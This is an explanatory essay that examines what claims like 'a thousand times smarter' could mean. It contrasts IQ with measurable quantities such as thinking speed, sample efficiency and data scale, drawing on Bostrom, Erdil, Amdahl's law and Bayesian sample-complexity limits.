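# What "a thousand times smarter" could mean: speed, sample efficiency and data scale as three senses of superintelligence

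## What "a thousand times smarter" could mean

Superintelligence usually means a machine intellect far beyond the human one. People who forecast it often say how many times smarter than humans it will be. Masayoshi Son, the founder and chief executive of SoftBank Group, a Japanese investment company and major backer of OpenAI, has done so more persistently than most. In his letter to shareholders, *Realizing Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) for the Evolution of Humanity*, Son (2024) forecast that a superintelligence ten thousand times more intelligent than humans would arrive in about ten years.

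Son has changed both the number and the comparison. At a trade show in Barcelona in 2017, he predicted a computer brain with an IQ of 10,000, against 100 for the average person, according to Fortune's *SoftBank Predicts Big Things for ARM’s Internet of Things Business* (2017). That is a factor of 100, but Pressman (2017), in *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says*, reported the same speech as a forecast of 1,000 times the average IQ. In 2023 Son predicted that AI would be ten times as intelligent as all of humanity by 2030, as Taylor (2023) reported in *Softbank’s CEO says you’ll end up like a mindless goldfish*. If intelligence simply added up across people, that would be some eighty billion times one person, and his figure of ten thousand the following year would be a retreat by a factor of eight million, though nobody took it as one. Press accounts of the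 2024 forecast also differed from Son's own text on the baseline. Daniel (2024), in *SoftBank’s billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth*, reported that he compared the machine with the most intelligent person alive.

Son partly explained the figure in December 2025, when he told the South Korean president that a human brain and a goldfish's differ by a factor of ten thousand, and that people would become the fish (The Jakarta Post, 2025). The comparison gives no unit for measuring intelligence. *软银CEO孙正义最新访谈*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), covers his latest restatement, made on a podcast by the investment firm Blackstone in autumn 2026. When the host brought up the old figure of ten thousand, Son replied that AI would without question become a thousand times smarter, however one defines it.

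The problem is the phrase "however one defines it." A factor of a thousand is a ratio between two amounts of the same quantity, so the claim has no definite meaning until the speaker names that quantity.

IQ scores can't tell us what "a thousand times smarter" means, because an IQ test ranks people rather than measuring an amount of intelligence. It compares a person with a sample of other people of the same age, and the test's makers convert the rank into a score by convention, with the average at 100 and each standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) worth 15 points. A score of 130 means that the person did better than about 98 percent of the sample. Nothing in this procedure fixes a zero, so ratios between scores have no meaning. If the makers had chosen an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the people who now score 100 and 130 would score 500 and 700, and the second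 would go from "1.3 times as intelligent" to "1.4 times as intelligent" without any change in either of them. Temperature in Celsius has the same defect. A temperature of 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, and in Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50.

Statisticians call a scale with a true zero, such as length, money or time, a ratio scale. Ratios stay the same under a change of units only on such a scale. IQ is not a ratio scale, so "twice the IQ" has no meaning even between two people, and larger figures make even less sense. An IQ of 200 would already be rarer than one in ten billion, and fewer than ten billion people are alive. An IQ of 10,000 would be 660 standard deviations above the average, and no population exists against which to rank it.

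One claim in Son's 2024 letter does pass the test. He wrote that superintelligence could cut traffic accidents to a ten-thousandth of today's level. Accidents can be counted and have a true zero, so the claim could turn out right or wrong. But it is about road safety rather than intelligence, and a machine might achieve that reduction just by driving slowly.

### Three countable quantities

Three things about a mind do have a true zero: the time it takes to think something through, the number of examples it needs to learn, and the amount of data it draws on.

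Speed-up is how many times faster a system completes the same chain of thought than a person does. With a speed-up of 1,000, an eight-hour working day of thought takes 29 seconds, and a working year of 250 such days takes two hours. By definition, the system takes the same steps in the same order and makes the same mistakes. A mediocre chess player sped up a thousandfold can spend a day's worth of thought on a move in half a minute, which surely helps, but the player still has only the ideas a mediocre player would have.

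Sample efficiency is how few examples or trials a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. If a person needs 20 hours of practice to drive a car acceptably, a learner a thousand times more sample-efficient needs 72 seconds. These are 72 seconds on the road at ordinary speed, and it is easy to confuse them with the 29 seconds of the previous paragraph. A little arithmetic keeps them apart. The time it takes to acquire a skill is roughly

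T = N × (t_think + t_world),

where N is the number of trials, t_think is the time the learner spends thinking about each one, and t_world is the time the world takes to deliver it. Speed-up shrinks only t_think, and sample efficiency shrinks N. A car takes as long to go round a bend whoever is at the wheel, so a learner with a speed-up of 1,000 and ordinary sample efficiency still spends most of 20 hours on the road, and must find the wait tedious. In a simulator that runs as fast as the learner does, t_world shrinks as well, and the two advantages multiply.

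A sample-efficiency ratio also depends on the level of skill being measured. A learner might need a thousandth as many examples as others to become passable, but just as many to become excellent. The ratio is therefore incomplete unless it specifies both the task and the skill level.

Data scale is the total amount of data from which a system has learned or can draw inferences. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for two hours a day reads about 660 million words in sixty years, and a thousand times that is about 660 billion words. Using a lifetime of reading as the baseline is a choice, but one that readers can inspect. Counting everything people see and hear, not only the words they read, would raise the human total and shrink the ratio.

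Speed, sample efficiency and data scale can vary independently. A system that had read a thousand lifetimes' worth of text, and needed all of it to reach an ordinary command of the language, would have enormous data scale but poor sample efficiency. Another system might learn any card game from a single hand but think no faster than a person. Calling both "a thousand times smarter" would hide how they differ.

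Speed, sample efficiency and data scale are all inputs, so a thousandfold advantage in any of them would not necessarily lead to a thousand times as many discoveries.

### Good's machine and Bostrom's three forms

Older definitions of superintelligence don't use multipliers. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*). Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

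Good's definition compares a machine with the best person at each activity. This requires no common scale, because a machine that beats everyone at everything ranks above people however one weighs chess against law or poetry. The definition doesn't specify how large the gap must be, beyond the word "far", or how the machine must achieve it. A machine could meet the definition by being very quick, by being very well read, or in some other way.

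In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence much as Good does, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. *Superintelligence 5*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, sets out the three forms he distinguishes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it improves with more members or better organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and its thinking is of vastly better quality, so it can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot. Bostrom compares this last form's advantage over humans to that of humans over other animals.

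Speed superintelligence is exactly the same thing as speed-up. Collective superintelligence can be measured by its number of members, but that number is not one of the three quantities. Ten times as many workers can read ten times as much, so a collective may gain in data scale, but it finishes sooner only if the task can be divided. In the summary's example of searching the internet for a single fact, a person sped up tenfold finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side find it only somewhat sooner than one would.

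Even when work can be divided, output may not grow in proportion to the number of workers. In the discussion beneath the summary, one commenter reported that, by his own count, significant advances per scientist had fallen by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He blamed the way science is organised, while others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One participant admitted that people on all sides, himself included, had little more than anecdotes to help them choose between these explanations. An informal count of "significant" advances is weak evidence for any particular number, but it gives some reason to doubt that a thousand researchers would produce a thousand times as much research as one.

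Sample efficiency and data scale have no form of their own in Bostrom's scheme. Sample efficiency could count as part of quality, since quick learners strike us as clever and learning quickly seems to be part of what people mean by a better mind. But quality also includes seeing which question to ask, or holding in view an argument that nobody else can, and neither is obviously a matter of needing fewer examples. Data scale is even harder to classify. A person of ordinary ability who had read everything could do things no scholar can, but it is unclear whether that person would have a better mind or the same mind with more knowledge.

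That leaves quality. According to *Superintelligence 5*, it is unclear what it would mean to make a mind's thinking some number of times better, partly because thinking can improve in more than one way. One could try to convert quality into another measure by asking how long an ordinary researcher would need to match what the better mind does in a day. The answer might be a year for some feats, but Bostrom is interested in tasks that people cannot do at all. Few would expect a chimpanzee to prove Pythagoras' theorem, even with a thousand times as long to think about triangles. The ratio is infinite for such tasks, where quality matters most, so it can't show how much smarter the better mind is.

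Bostrom distinguishes the direct reach of each form of superintelligence, meaning the tasks it is good at as it stands, from its indirect reach, which includes whatever it could build. He argues that the three forms differ in direct reach but have the same indirect reach, because any of them could in time develop the other two. A fast mind, for example, might spend its extra centuries designing a better one. If he is right, measurable advantages are worth measuring even for people who care only about quality, because they could lead to it. The argument assumes that the fast mind is capable of the design work, and the chimpanzee example is a reason to treat that as a substantial assumption.

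### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, think that what they call the linear model of intelligence is mistaken. On this model, all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, along a single line, with narrow AI below us, human-level AI beside us, and superintelligence above. They note that talk of exponentially growing intelligence depends on this model, because an exponential curve needs a single quantity on its vertical axis.

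Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it is more general the wider the range of goals and environments. There are a great many of both. To get a single number, someone would have to list the kinds of task, score the system on each, and decide how much each score counts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine such a procedure, Model X, that assigns a system an intelligence of 3.56. They say there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible but gives a very different result, and that no fact about the system settles which is correct. Humans are not a neutral standard either. We learn languages easily, but we reason badly about abstract propositions and have tiny working memories, and we tend to want to test machines on tasks we happen to be good at.

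Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and sometimes combining real insight with errors hardly any person would make within a single domain. For example, image-recognition programs can badly misidentify adversarial images, which are pictures altered so slightly that people see no difference. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer to explain these errors as consistent responses to features of the image that people cannot see. Critics took the errors as proof that the programs understood nothing, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that nobody treats optical illusions as proof of human stupidity. One absurd failure therefore does not show that a system lacks broad ability. Nor is a high IQ score evidence of broad ability in a machine, because the score at best correlates with other abilities in humans, and no one has established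 that the same correlation holds in machines.

The two philosophers note that the more weakly abilities are correlated, the more information is lost by reducing them to one number. The strength of this argument therefore depends on how weak the correlation is. If systems that did better at mathematics also reliably did better at law, planning and conversation, a single ranking would lose little, and the choice between Model X and Model Y would hardly matter. Weak correlation is easy to believe across species, given bats and octopuses, but much less clear between one AI model and its successor.

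Even a perfect correlation, however, would not justify a multiplier, because it would only rank minds from first to last, and a ranking has no ratios. IQ has the same limitation. Son's figure of a thousand therefore fails whether or not the linear model does.

Good's definition holds up better because it doesn't require ranking intelligence on a single scale. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that anything will satisfy it. They think people will probably remain better in some areas as long as machines are built differently from us, and that an uneven "hyperintelligence" (a term they take from the philosopher Susan Schneider) is much more likely than a machine that outperforms us at practically everything.

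The main form of the objection does not apply to time, examples and data, because each is a count of one kind of thing and needs no weighting. A milder form applies to sample efficiency. A learner may need a thousandth as many examples as a human for one skill and ten times as many for another, and averaging the two ratios would be as arbitrary as Model X. It is better to report the ratio for each skill separately. Psychology's old distinction between crystallised intelligence (accumulated knowledge and skill) and fluid intelligence (flexible reasoning about new problems) raises the same problem, since Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that any weighting of the two would be arbitrary. Data scale contributes mostly to crystallised intelligence, while sample efficiency is closer to fluid intelligence and to the AI researcher François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring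 new skills.

### How a language model learns and runs

Most of the evidence about speed, sample efficiency and data scale in machines comes from language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and a few terms recur in it.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens. A token is a short string of characters, often a whole common word or a piece of a rarer one, and averages about three quarters of an English word. Engineers measure a model's speed in tokens per second and the amount of text it has read in total tokens. The 660 million words read by the reader above would be roughly 880 million tokens.

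A model stores what it has learned in its parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has billions of them. During training, a program shows the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next token, compares the prediction with the actual token, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The program repeats this through the whole body of text. Developers usually then train the model in other ways, such as rewarding it for solving problems. Finally, they freeze the parameters and put the model to use. Engineers call this last phase inference, although it has no special connection to drawing conclusions from evidence.

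The split between training and use has no close parallel in people, who keep learning while they work. We therefore have to ask which phase any claim about machine learning concerns. A model that may have needed trillions of tokens in training can later pick up a new task from three examples in the prompt (the text the user gives it). This is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's parameters. When the conversation ends, the model retains nothing from it unless someone saves the text and supplies it again. Whether such a model counts as an efficient learner depends on whether we include the training tokens.

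The same difficulty arises for people, and the concept that deals with it is the prior, which is what a learner assumes before it sees the data. Suppose a coin lands heads three times running. A learner who began with no opinion, treating every possible bias as equally likely, should now put the chance of heads on the next throw at 4 in 5. A learner whose experience of coins is worth a hundred earlier throws, half of them heads, should put it at 53 in 103, or barely over one half. The second learner's answer depends mostly on its prior, and if the coin is an ordinary one, that answer is far better than the first learner's, from the same three throws. Priors can come from inheritance, from earlier learning, or from a designer who built them in. The learner driver with 20 hours of practice also has some seventeen years of watching objects move, and a brain that evolution shaped for the purpose.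 A fair count of the examples a learner has used therefore needs a stated starting point.

Finally, the usefulness of speed depends on whether the work is serial or parallel. In serial work, each step needs the result of the one before, as in a long proof where every lemma rests on the last. Parallel work can be split into parts that are done at the same time. A thousand clerks, for example, could each check one of a thousand unrelated contracts for a missing signature and finish in the time one contract takes. A language model ordinarily writes one token after another, each depending on all the earlier ones, so producing a single answer is serial. But the model's parameters are numbers, so the operator can load them onto many machines and run copies in parallel. A company with enough hardware can run a thousand copies, which would check the contracts a thousand times sooner than one copy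 would but finish the proof hardly any sooner.

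## The theory of thinking a thousand times faster

The case for a very large speed-up starts with the speed of digital components. According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom argues that they are about ten million times faster than neurons and exchange signals about two million times faster. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superintelligence with present methods would end in human extinction, make a more cautious argument in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

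A neuron signals by firing spikes, which are short electrical pulses, and Yudkowsky and Soares put its top rate at a hundred a second. A transistor, the basic switch in a chip, can change state billions of times a second. Nobody knows how many switches in a row it would take to do the work of one spike, so Yudkowsky and Soares assume a thousand. At a billion switches a second, a circuit would then do the work of a million spikes every second, 10,000 times the neuron's top rate.

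A hundred spikes a second is too low for the fastest neurons. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2016), in *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex*, recorded from 92 fast-spiking neurons in tissue that surgeons had removed from 24 patients. They drove each cell with stronger and stronger current until its spikes began to fail. The cells' maximum rate averaged 338 spikes a second when measured over half a second, and 453 when calculated from the shortest gap between two spikes. Using 453 in the calculation cuts the speed-up from 10,000 to about 2,200, which is still more than a thousand.

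The assumption of a thousand switches matters more. It covers only the passing on of a spike, not the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if this computation took well over a thousand switches in series, because biology tends to do things in parallel, but they acknowledge that scientists have no agreed figure. Their claim is about how fast human-style thought could run in principle, once somebody knew the right computation and had built hardware for it. They say they are not estimating how much computation it would take to simulate a neuron in full.

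### Why a fast chip can run a slow model

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Ege Erdil, then a researcher at the AI trends group Epoch AI, objects to a cruder form of the argument, which calculates the speed of AI thought by dividing a chip's clock speed by a neuron's firing rate. He works through the delays in an Nvidia A100, whose clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second. A language model consists mostly of matrix multiplications (operations on large grids of numbers), and the A100 needs about 100 microseconds to do one efficiently. A large model might have 100 layers with two such multiplications in each, and each multiplication has to wait for the previous one. Each token therefore takes 20 milliseconds, during which the clock ticks 28 million times.

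Erdil thinks that systems lose serial speed as they become more general. He estimates that computers multiply whole numbers at least ten orders of magnitude faster than people, but produce text only slightly more than one order of magnitude faster. A calculator is much faster than GPT-4 but isn't considered a better thinker.

Adding chips helps only up to a point. In a simple model from Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, the time per token on n chips is

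t = a(√n − 1) + b/n,

where b is the time one chip would need to read all the model's parameters from memory, and the term with a is the time the chips spend exchanging results. More chips shrink the reading time and lengthen the exchanges. For a model with 70 billion parameters on Nvidia's H100 chip, b is about 42 milliseconds and the best number of chips is 26, which brings the time per token down to a little over 4 milliseconds. So 26 times the hardware buys ten times the speed, and going well beyond 26 makes the model slower, whatever its owner is willing to pay. At the best setting for each model, the time per token grows roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. A model a hundred times larger is then about ten times slower.

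These limits apply to particular chips and to one way of building models. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues at Nvidia, 2025) found that better memory could take large models past 2,000 tokens a second for a single user, but that reaching 10,000 would need smaller models, shorter contexts or new algorithms.

In the discussion under Erdil's post, an engineer who works on AI chips proposed giving every connection in the network its own multiplier. He estimated that such a machine could run one or two million times faster than the brain but would need some 300,000 times the silicon. Erdil answered that such a chip for a brain-sized network would cover about two square kilometres, so the speed of light would limit its clock to roughly 300,000 ticks a second. That is still 300 times the engineer's figure for the brain, though a network with many layers needs many ticks for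 each pass. The engineer replied that one would use thousands of separate chips, each with its own clock. Another commenter noted that a processor gives off about 1,000 watts of heat per cubic centimetre and a brain about a hundredth of a watt, so hardware can use far more energy for speed in the same space.

Gwern Branwen's essay *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* is optimistic about how much faster models can get. He starts from a programming task that a model on specialised hardware finished in 1,500 milliseconds, and lists ten ways to shorten that time. They include faster clocks with aggressive cooling, chips with one model's parameters wired in permanently, and light instead of electric current. He would not be surprised if all ten together cut the time to 10 milliseconds, a further factor of 150. He writes that no law of nature limits thought to the human pace. Several of his methods,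 such as pruning the model's reasoning or training it to skip steps, shorten the chain of thought rather than run the same chain faster, so not all of the 150 is speed-up as defined here. The 10-millisecond figure is also an informed guess, and he doubts that anyone would need complicated programs in milliseconds.

Erdil's objection shows that thinking speed can't be inferred from clock speed, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't rely on that inference, since they already allow a thousand transistor switches for every neural spike. His objection does show that fast transistors alone wouldn't make a general mind run a thousand times faster than a person. Designers would have to aim for that speed, and probably sacrifice some quality or spend a great deal of money to get it.

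### What the speed buys

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a copy of a human brain that runs 10,000 times faster than the original (quoted in Milan 2024, *On the potential of superfast minds*). It could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. If a friend dropped a teacup, it could order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap before the cup landed.

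The thesis had better be in philosophy or pure mathematics. If it needs laboratory work, the fast mind waits for the laboratory like everyone else, and at a speed-up of 1,000 an experiment that lasts a week feels like 19 years. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to describe the limits of parallel computers, gives the overall gain:

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/k).

Here p is the share of the original working time spent thinking, k is how many times faster the thinking becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole job is done. This formula is the earlier one for learning time, rewritten with p = t_think / (t_think + t_world).

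| Share of work that is thinking (p) | k = 10 | k = 1,000 | k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |

If thinking accounts for half of the time a project takes, a thousandfold speed-up in thinking cuts the total to about half, and a millionfold speed-up barely improves on that. For a thousandfold speed-up to make the whole project 500 times faster, thinking must account for 99.9 percent of the time. Very few jobs are like that, although some mathematics and programming may be.

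The formula assumes that the fast mind does the job in the same way, but it probably wouldn't. Someone with 19 subjective years between experiments would have good reason to learn more from each result, plan the next experiment to settle several questions at once, or write a simulation that makes some experiments unnecessary. All of these reduce the time spent waiting as well as the time spent thinking. How much they could reduce the waiting depends on the field. Good simulators of bridges already exist, but building a good simulator of a human liver would take many experiments.

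Thinking 1,000 times faster can help little even with work that consists entirely of thinking. On some problems each further step doubles the work, as when a planner has to consider two options at every stage and follow up all of them. Ten doublings multiply the work by 1,024, so a mind that does 1,000 times as much thinking can plan only about ten steps further, such as 50 steps ahead instead of 40. In a game with 30 legal moves at each turn, searching every line of play two turns deeper takes 900 times as much work, which uses up nearly all of the thousandfold advantage. The gain is larger on problems where the work grows more slowly. If it grows with the square of the problem's size, 1,000 times as much thinking can handle a problem about 32 times as large, and if it grows in proportion to size, a problem 1,000 times as large.

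A better mind avoids the doubling by not following up most of the options. One commenter on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* gave the example of correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move. He said that human experts for a long time gained more from the extra time than chess programs did, because they analysed a few important lines very deeply while the programs spread their effort over a rapidly growing number of positions. Erdil replied that programs of the 1990s on ordinary computers could still match the best players if they had far more time than the players did. Both claims can be true, because a bad search given enough time catches up with a good one whose time is fixed, but it can need more time than any available speed-up would provide.

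### A thousand copies

An operator who cannot make a model faster can usually run more copies of it. But 1,000 copies can match one copy running at 1,000 times the speed only if the work can be done in parallel, and the total amount of computation doesn't show whether it can. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. A stack of easy puzzles may need as much computation as one hard puzzle, but more processors speed up only the stack, because each blank in the hard puzzle depends on others.

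Liu and colleagues define this using complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. A problem is parallel if a circuit of reasonable size can solve it in a number of successive layers that grows far more slowly than the problem's size (as a power of its logarithm). Otherwise it is inherently serial. Like most theorists, they assume that some problems with efficient step-by-step solutions are inherently serial. Their proposed examples are the motion of many colliding bodies, long sequences of decisions and mathematical question answering. The definition concerns the general case, but many particular instances have shortcuts, and an approximate answer that can be computed in parallel is often good enough.

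*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) gives a cleaner illustration. There are two separate chains of randomly labelled points, and a reasoner must work out which of two end points lies on the same chain as a given starting point. If it can look up only one point's neighbours at a time, it has to walk along a chain. The paper proves that a reasoner allowed to look up fewer than about half the points on a chain is right exactly half the time, and that a vote among a thousand such reasoners is no more accurate. One reasoner with enough steps is always right. On more complicated graphs, the paper shows that parallel reasoners with too few steps need a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the size of the graph. In its tests of language models, making up for a small cut in the length of reasoning sometimes took a large increase in the number of parallel attempts.

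They chose the task to bring out the difference, so the result doesn't show how common such tasks are. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a similar result on long chains of simple steps, where a majority vote among parallel answers barely improved a model's accuracy, but using the same number of tokens for reasoning improved it a lot. On school and competition mathematics, parallel attempts can work better. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) tested small reasoning models with a fixed budget of 16,000 tokens and found parallel attempts around 22 percent more accurate than prompting one attempt to keep thinking.

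Parallel attempts work well when each has a reasonable chance of success and somebody can recognise the right answer. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance, a thousand independent attempts have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one success. If each has a one in a million chance, that falls to 0.1 percent.

A mind running a thousand times faster can do the work of a thousand normal-speed copies in the same time by taking their tasks in turn. The copies can't match its speed on serial work, where each step depends on the last. The main advantage a group may have over one fast mind is variety, since its members may approach a problem differently, but copies of one model offer little of this. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, remarks that one Einstein and one Bohr together might have made faster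 progress on quantum mechanics than a hundred Einsteins.

Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, argues that adding researchers doesn't reliably multiply output the way adding robot factories does, because two teams that write the same paper have produced only one paper. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work, prevent duplication, and combine the results, and someone has to invent the methods for doing each. He says that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because improvements take several rounds of design and testing. He expects machine researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, though still within limits.

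### Vinge's dog

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge thought speed alone was the less interesting kind of superintelligence. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), he calls a sped-up human-equivalent mind "weak superhumanity". He imagines a dog's mind running very fast and asks, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He plainly expects the answer to be no.

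Four years later Bostrom raised the same question on a mailing list. In *Genius dogs* (1997), he pointed out that any person of normal intelligence, with enough scrap paper, can act as a universal computer, a machine that can carry out any procedure anyone can write down. He then imagined a house of dogs that together simulated such a computer to perform feats of genius. Sandberg (1997), in *Re: Genius dogs*, replied that the intelligence would belong to the system and not to the dogs, just as ours doesn't belong to our neurons. He added that an uploaded dog would remain a dog even if it lived for millennia, and that speeding up a mind lets it solve more problems in a given time without improving its solutions.

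That seems right about dogs but too strong about people. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years before he announced a proof in 1993, and he needed roughly another year to repair a gap in it. If he had stopped after two years, he would have had no proof at all. Players of correspondence chess find moves that they would miss with a clock running. In both cases, more thinking of the same quality led to a better result because people, unlike dogs, can write down a partial result, check it, and continue from there the next day. Bostrom's scrap paper matters for the same reason.

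More time alone is not enough to solve some problems. Many mathematicians spent years on Fermat's Last Theorem without getting anywhere, and thinking a thousand times faster might only have made them fail sooner. A person can follow any written procedure, but someone has to think of the procedure first. Speed multiplies whatever progress a mind is already able to make on a problem, so a mind that can make none, like a chimpanzee faced with Pythagoras' theorem, would still make none if it thought faster.

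The rate can also fall to zero. Vinge suspected that a mind of fixed capacity would, after a few thousand years, look more like a repeating tape loop than a person, and that a merely fast mind would burn out within weeks of outside time. Language models show something like this much earlier. In *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026) had models repeatedly revise their own answers to mathematical problems and games, in 27 combinations of model, method and test. In 53.8 percent of the runs, the model settled within four rounds into a set of answers that it then rarely left. These answers were often right, but the team estimated that at least 7.7 percent of the sets held only wrong answers to problems that the same model could solve from a different start. Switching between two different models during the run cut the share of runs that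 got stuck by 21 percentage points, and the runs then solved problems that parallel attempts with the same computing budget had missed. A thousand times more thinking is therefore worth much less to a mind that stops having new ideas after the fourth attempt, though adding variety can help.

### The slow company

None of this gives a figure for a whole field of research, where thinking, experiments and teamwork mix. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, try to get one for AI research by running the comparison backwards. Few people have good intuitions about researchers who think 50 times faster than we do. It may be easier to imagine researchers who are 50 times slower, and ask how much they would get done. They describe three companies, with chips counted in Nvidia H100s:

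| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All at today's median | Today's mixture | All among the world's best |
| Chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing (chip-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company in the near future. AutomatedCorp stands for the same company once AI systems do its research, with the 50 years packed into one calendar year. All three companies have the same total computing, so only the labour differs.

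Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves in its week. He argues that if having fewer, slower staff reduces progress that much, having more, faster staff should increase it by a similar factor. He expects at least a tenfold gain, and his best guess is twentyfold. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would do much worse than NormalCorp but AutomatedCorp would do only slightly better has to explain why returns to labour run out just at the human level. He imagines aliens 50 times slower than us asking the same question about a company like NormalCorp. They would be wrong to conclude that extra speed was useless.

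The twentyfold gain is small compared with the inputs, which are 50 times the speed, 50 times the staff and better people. The 50-fold speed includes a factor of three for working around the clock, so thought itself is at most about 17 times human speed. Greenblatt assumes steeply falling returns to headcount, so that going from 4,000 to 200,000 people helps no more than going from 800 to 4,000. By Amdahl's law, if the 50-fold speed-up alone produced the twentyfold gain, thinking would have to make up 97 percent of the work. If extra staff and talent produced some of the gain, that share could be lower.

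Commenters on *Slow corporations* disputed the symmetry between SlowCorp and AutomatedCorp. One noted that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher and could not complete an ordinary training run in a week. The commenter argued that SlowCorp would fail mostly because AI research has adapted to a different ratio of people to chips, and that AutomatedCorp, with decades to adapt, would face no matching handicap or benefit. A fair comparison would use a SlowCorp that had developed under its constraints, but the commenter found it impossible to guess how that company would do. Another suggested that progress is limited by the number of experiments near the largest feasible scale, which faster staff cannot increase. Greenblatt answered that the company could run many more experiments on smaller models. A third commenter warned that a thousand research groups might have the same 20 insights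 50 times over, and preferred an estimate of tenfold to twentyfold.

These objections make the thought experiment a weaker source of numbers, because the tenfold loss it starts from is a guess. But anyone who believes that labour matters a lot below the human level and hardly at all above it still has to answer its question. AI researchers whom Forethought interviewed for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* estimated that abundant AI labour would raise the pace of progress to between 2 and 20 times today's, and stressed how unsure they were. Under Amdahl's law, infinitely fast labour would speed up the work by a factor of 2 if thinking makes up half of it, and by a factor of 20 if thinking makes up 95 percent.

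## The theory of learning from a thousandth of the examples

A mind that thinks a thousand times faster still needs as many trials to learn something as a person does, unless it also learns more from each one. How much it can learn from each trial depends partly on the mind and partly on the evidence, which sets an exact limit for simple problems.

### What one observation is worth

Bayes' theorem is the rule of probability for revising a belief when new evidence comes in. For two competing hypotheses it reads

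new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. This ratio depends only on the hypotheses and the observation. A genius and a dunce who both understand the hypotheses should shift their odds by the same factor, and neither can get a larger one by thinking harder.

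Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 60 percent of the time, and a learner starts with even odds. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the biased coin by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. If the coin is in fact biased, ten typical flips contain six heads and four tails, which together multiply the odds by only 1.22. The number of flips needed to reach odds of 100 to 1 is roughly

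n = ln(100) / D, where D = 0.6 ln(1.2) + 0.4 ln(0.8) ≈ 0.0201.

D is the average evidence in one flip, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The ideal learner needs about 230 flips on average. A lucky learner can finish sooner, because 26 heads in a row would be enough, but the biased coin produces that run only about once in 600,000 tries. A thousandth of 230 flips is less than a quarter of one flip, so no learner can settle this question a thousand times more efficiently than the ideal one.

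The sample complexity of a hypothesis test is the smallest number of independent samples needed to tell two hypotheses apart at a given risk of error. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, study how this number depends on the two distributions and the errors allowed. For example, it takes seven flips to tell a two-headed coin from a fair one at odds better than 100 to 1, but about 23,000 if the coin lands heads 51 percent of the time.

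These limits apply only to learning about a coin by flipping it. Someone who sees under a microscope that the coin is bent has a different kind of evidence and may not need to flip it at all.

A superhuman learner's room for improvement over people therefore depends on how close people already are to the ideal. Psychologists measure this as efficiency, which *Five dichotomies in the psychophysics of ensemble perception* defines as the sample size an ideal observer would need divided by the sample size the person was given. Some simple perceptual tasks leave little room for improvement. *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making* cites an efficiency of 83 percent for noticing a small increase in contrast (with a standard error of 15 points) and 50 percent for detecting symmetry. An ideal observer would be about 1.2 times as efficient as people in the first task and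 twice as efficient in the second.

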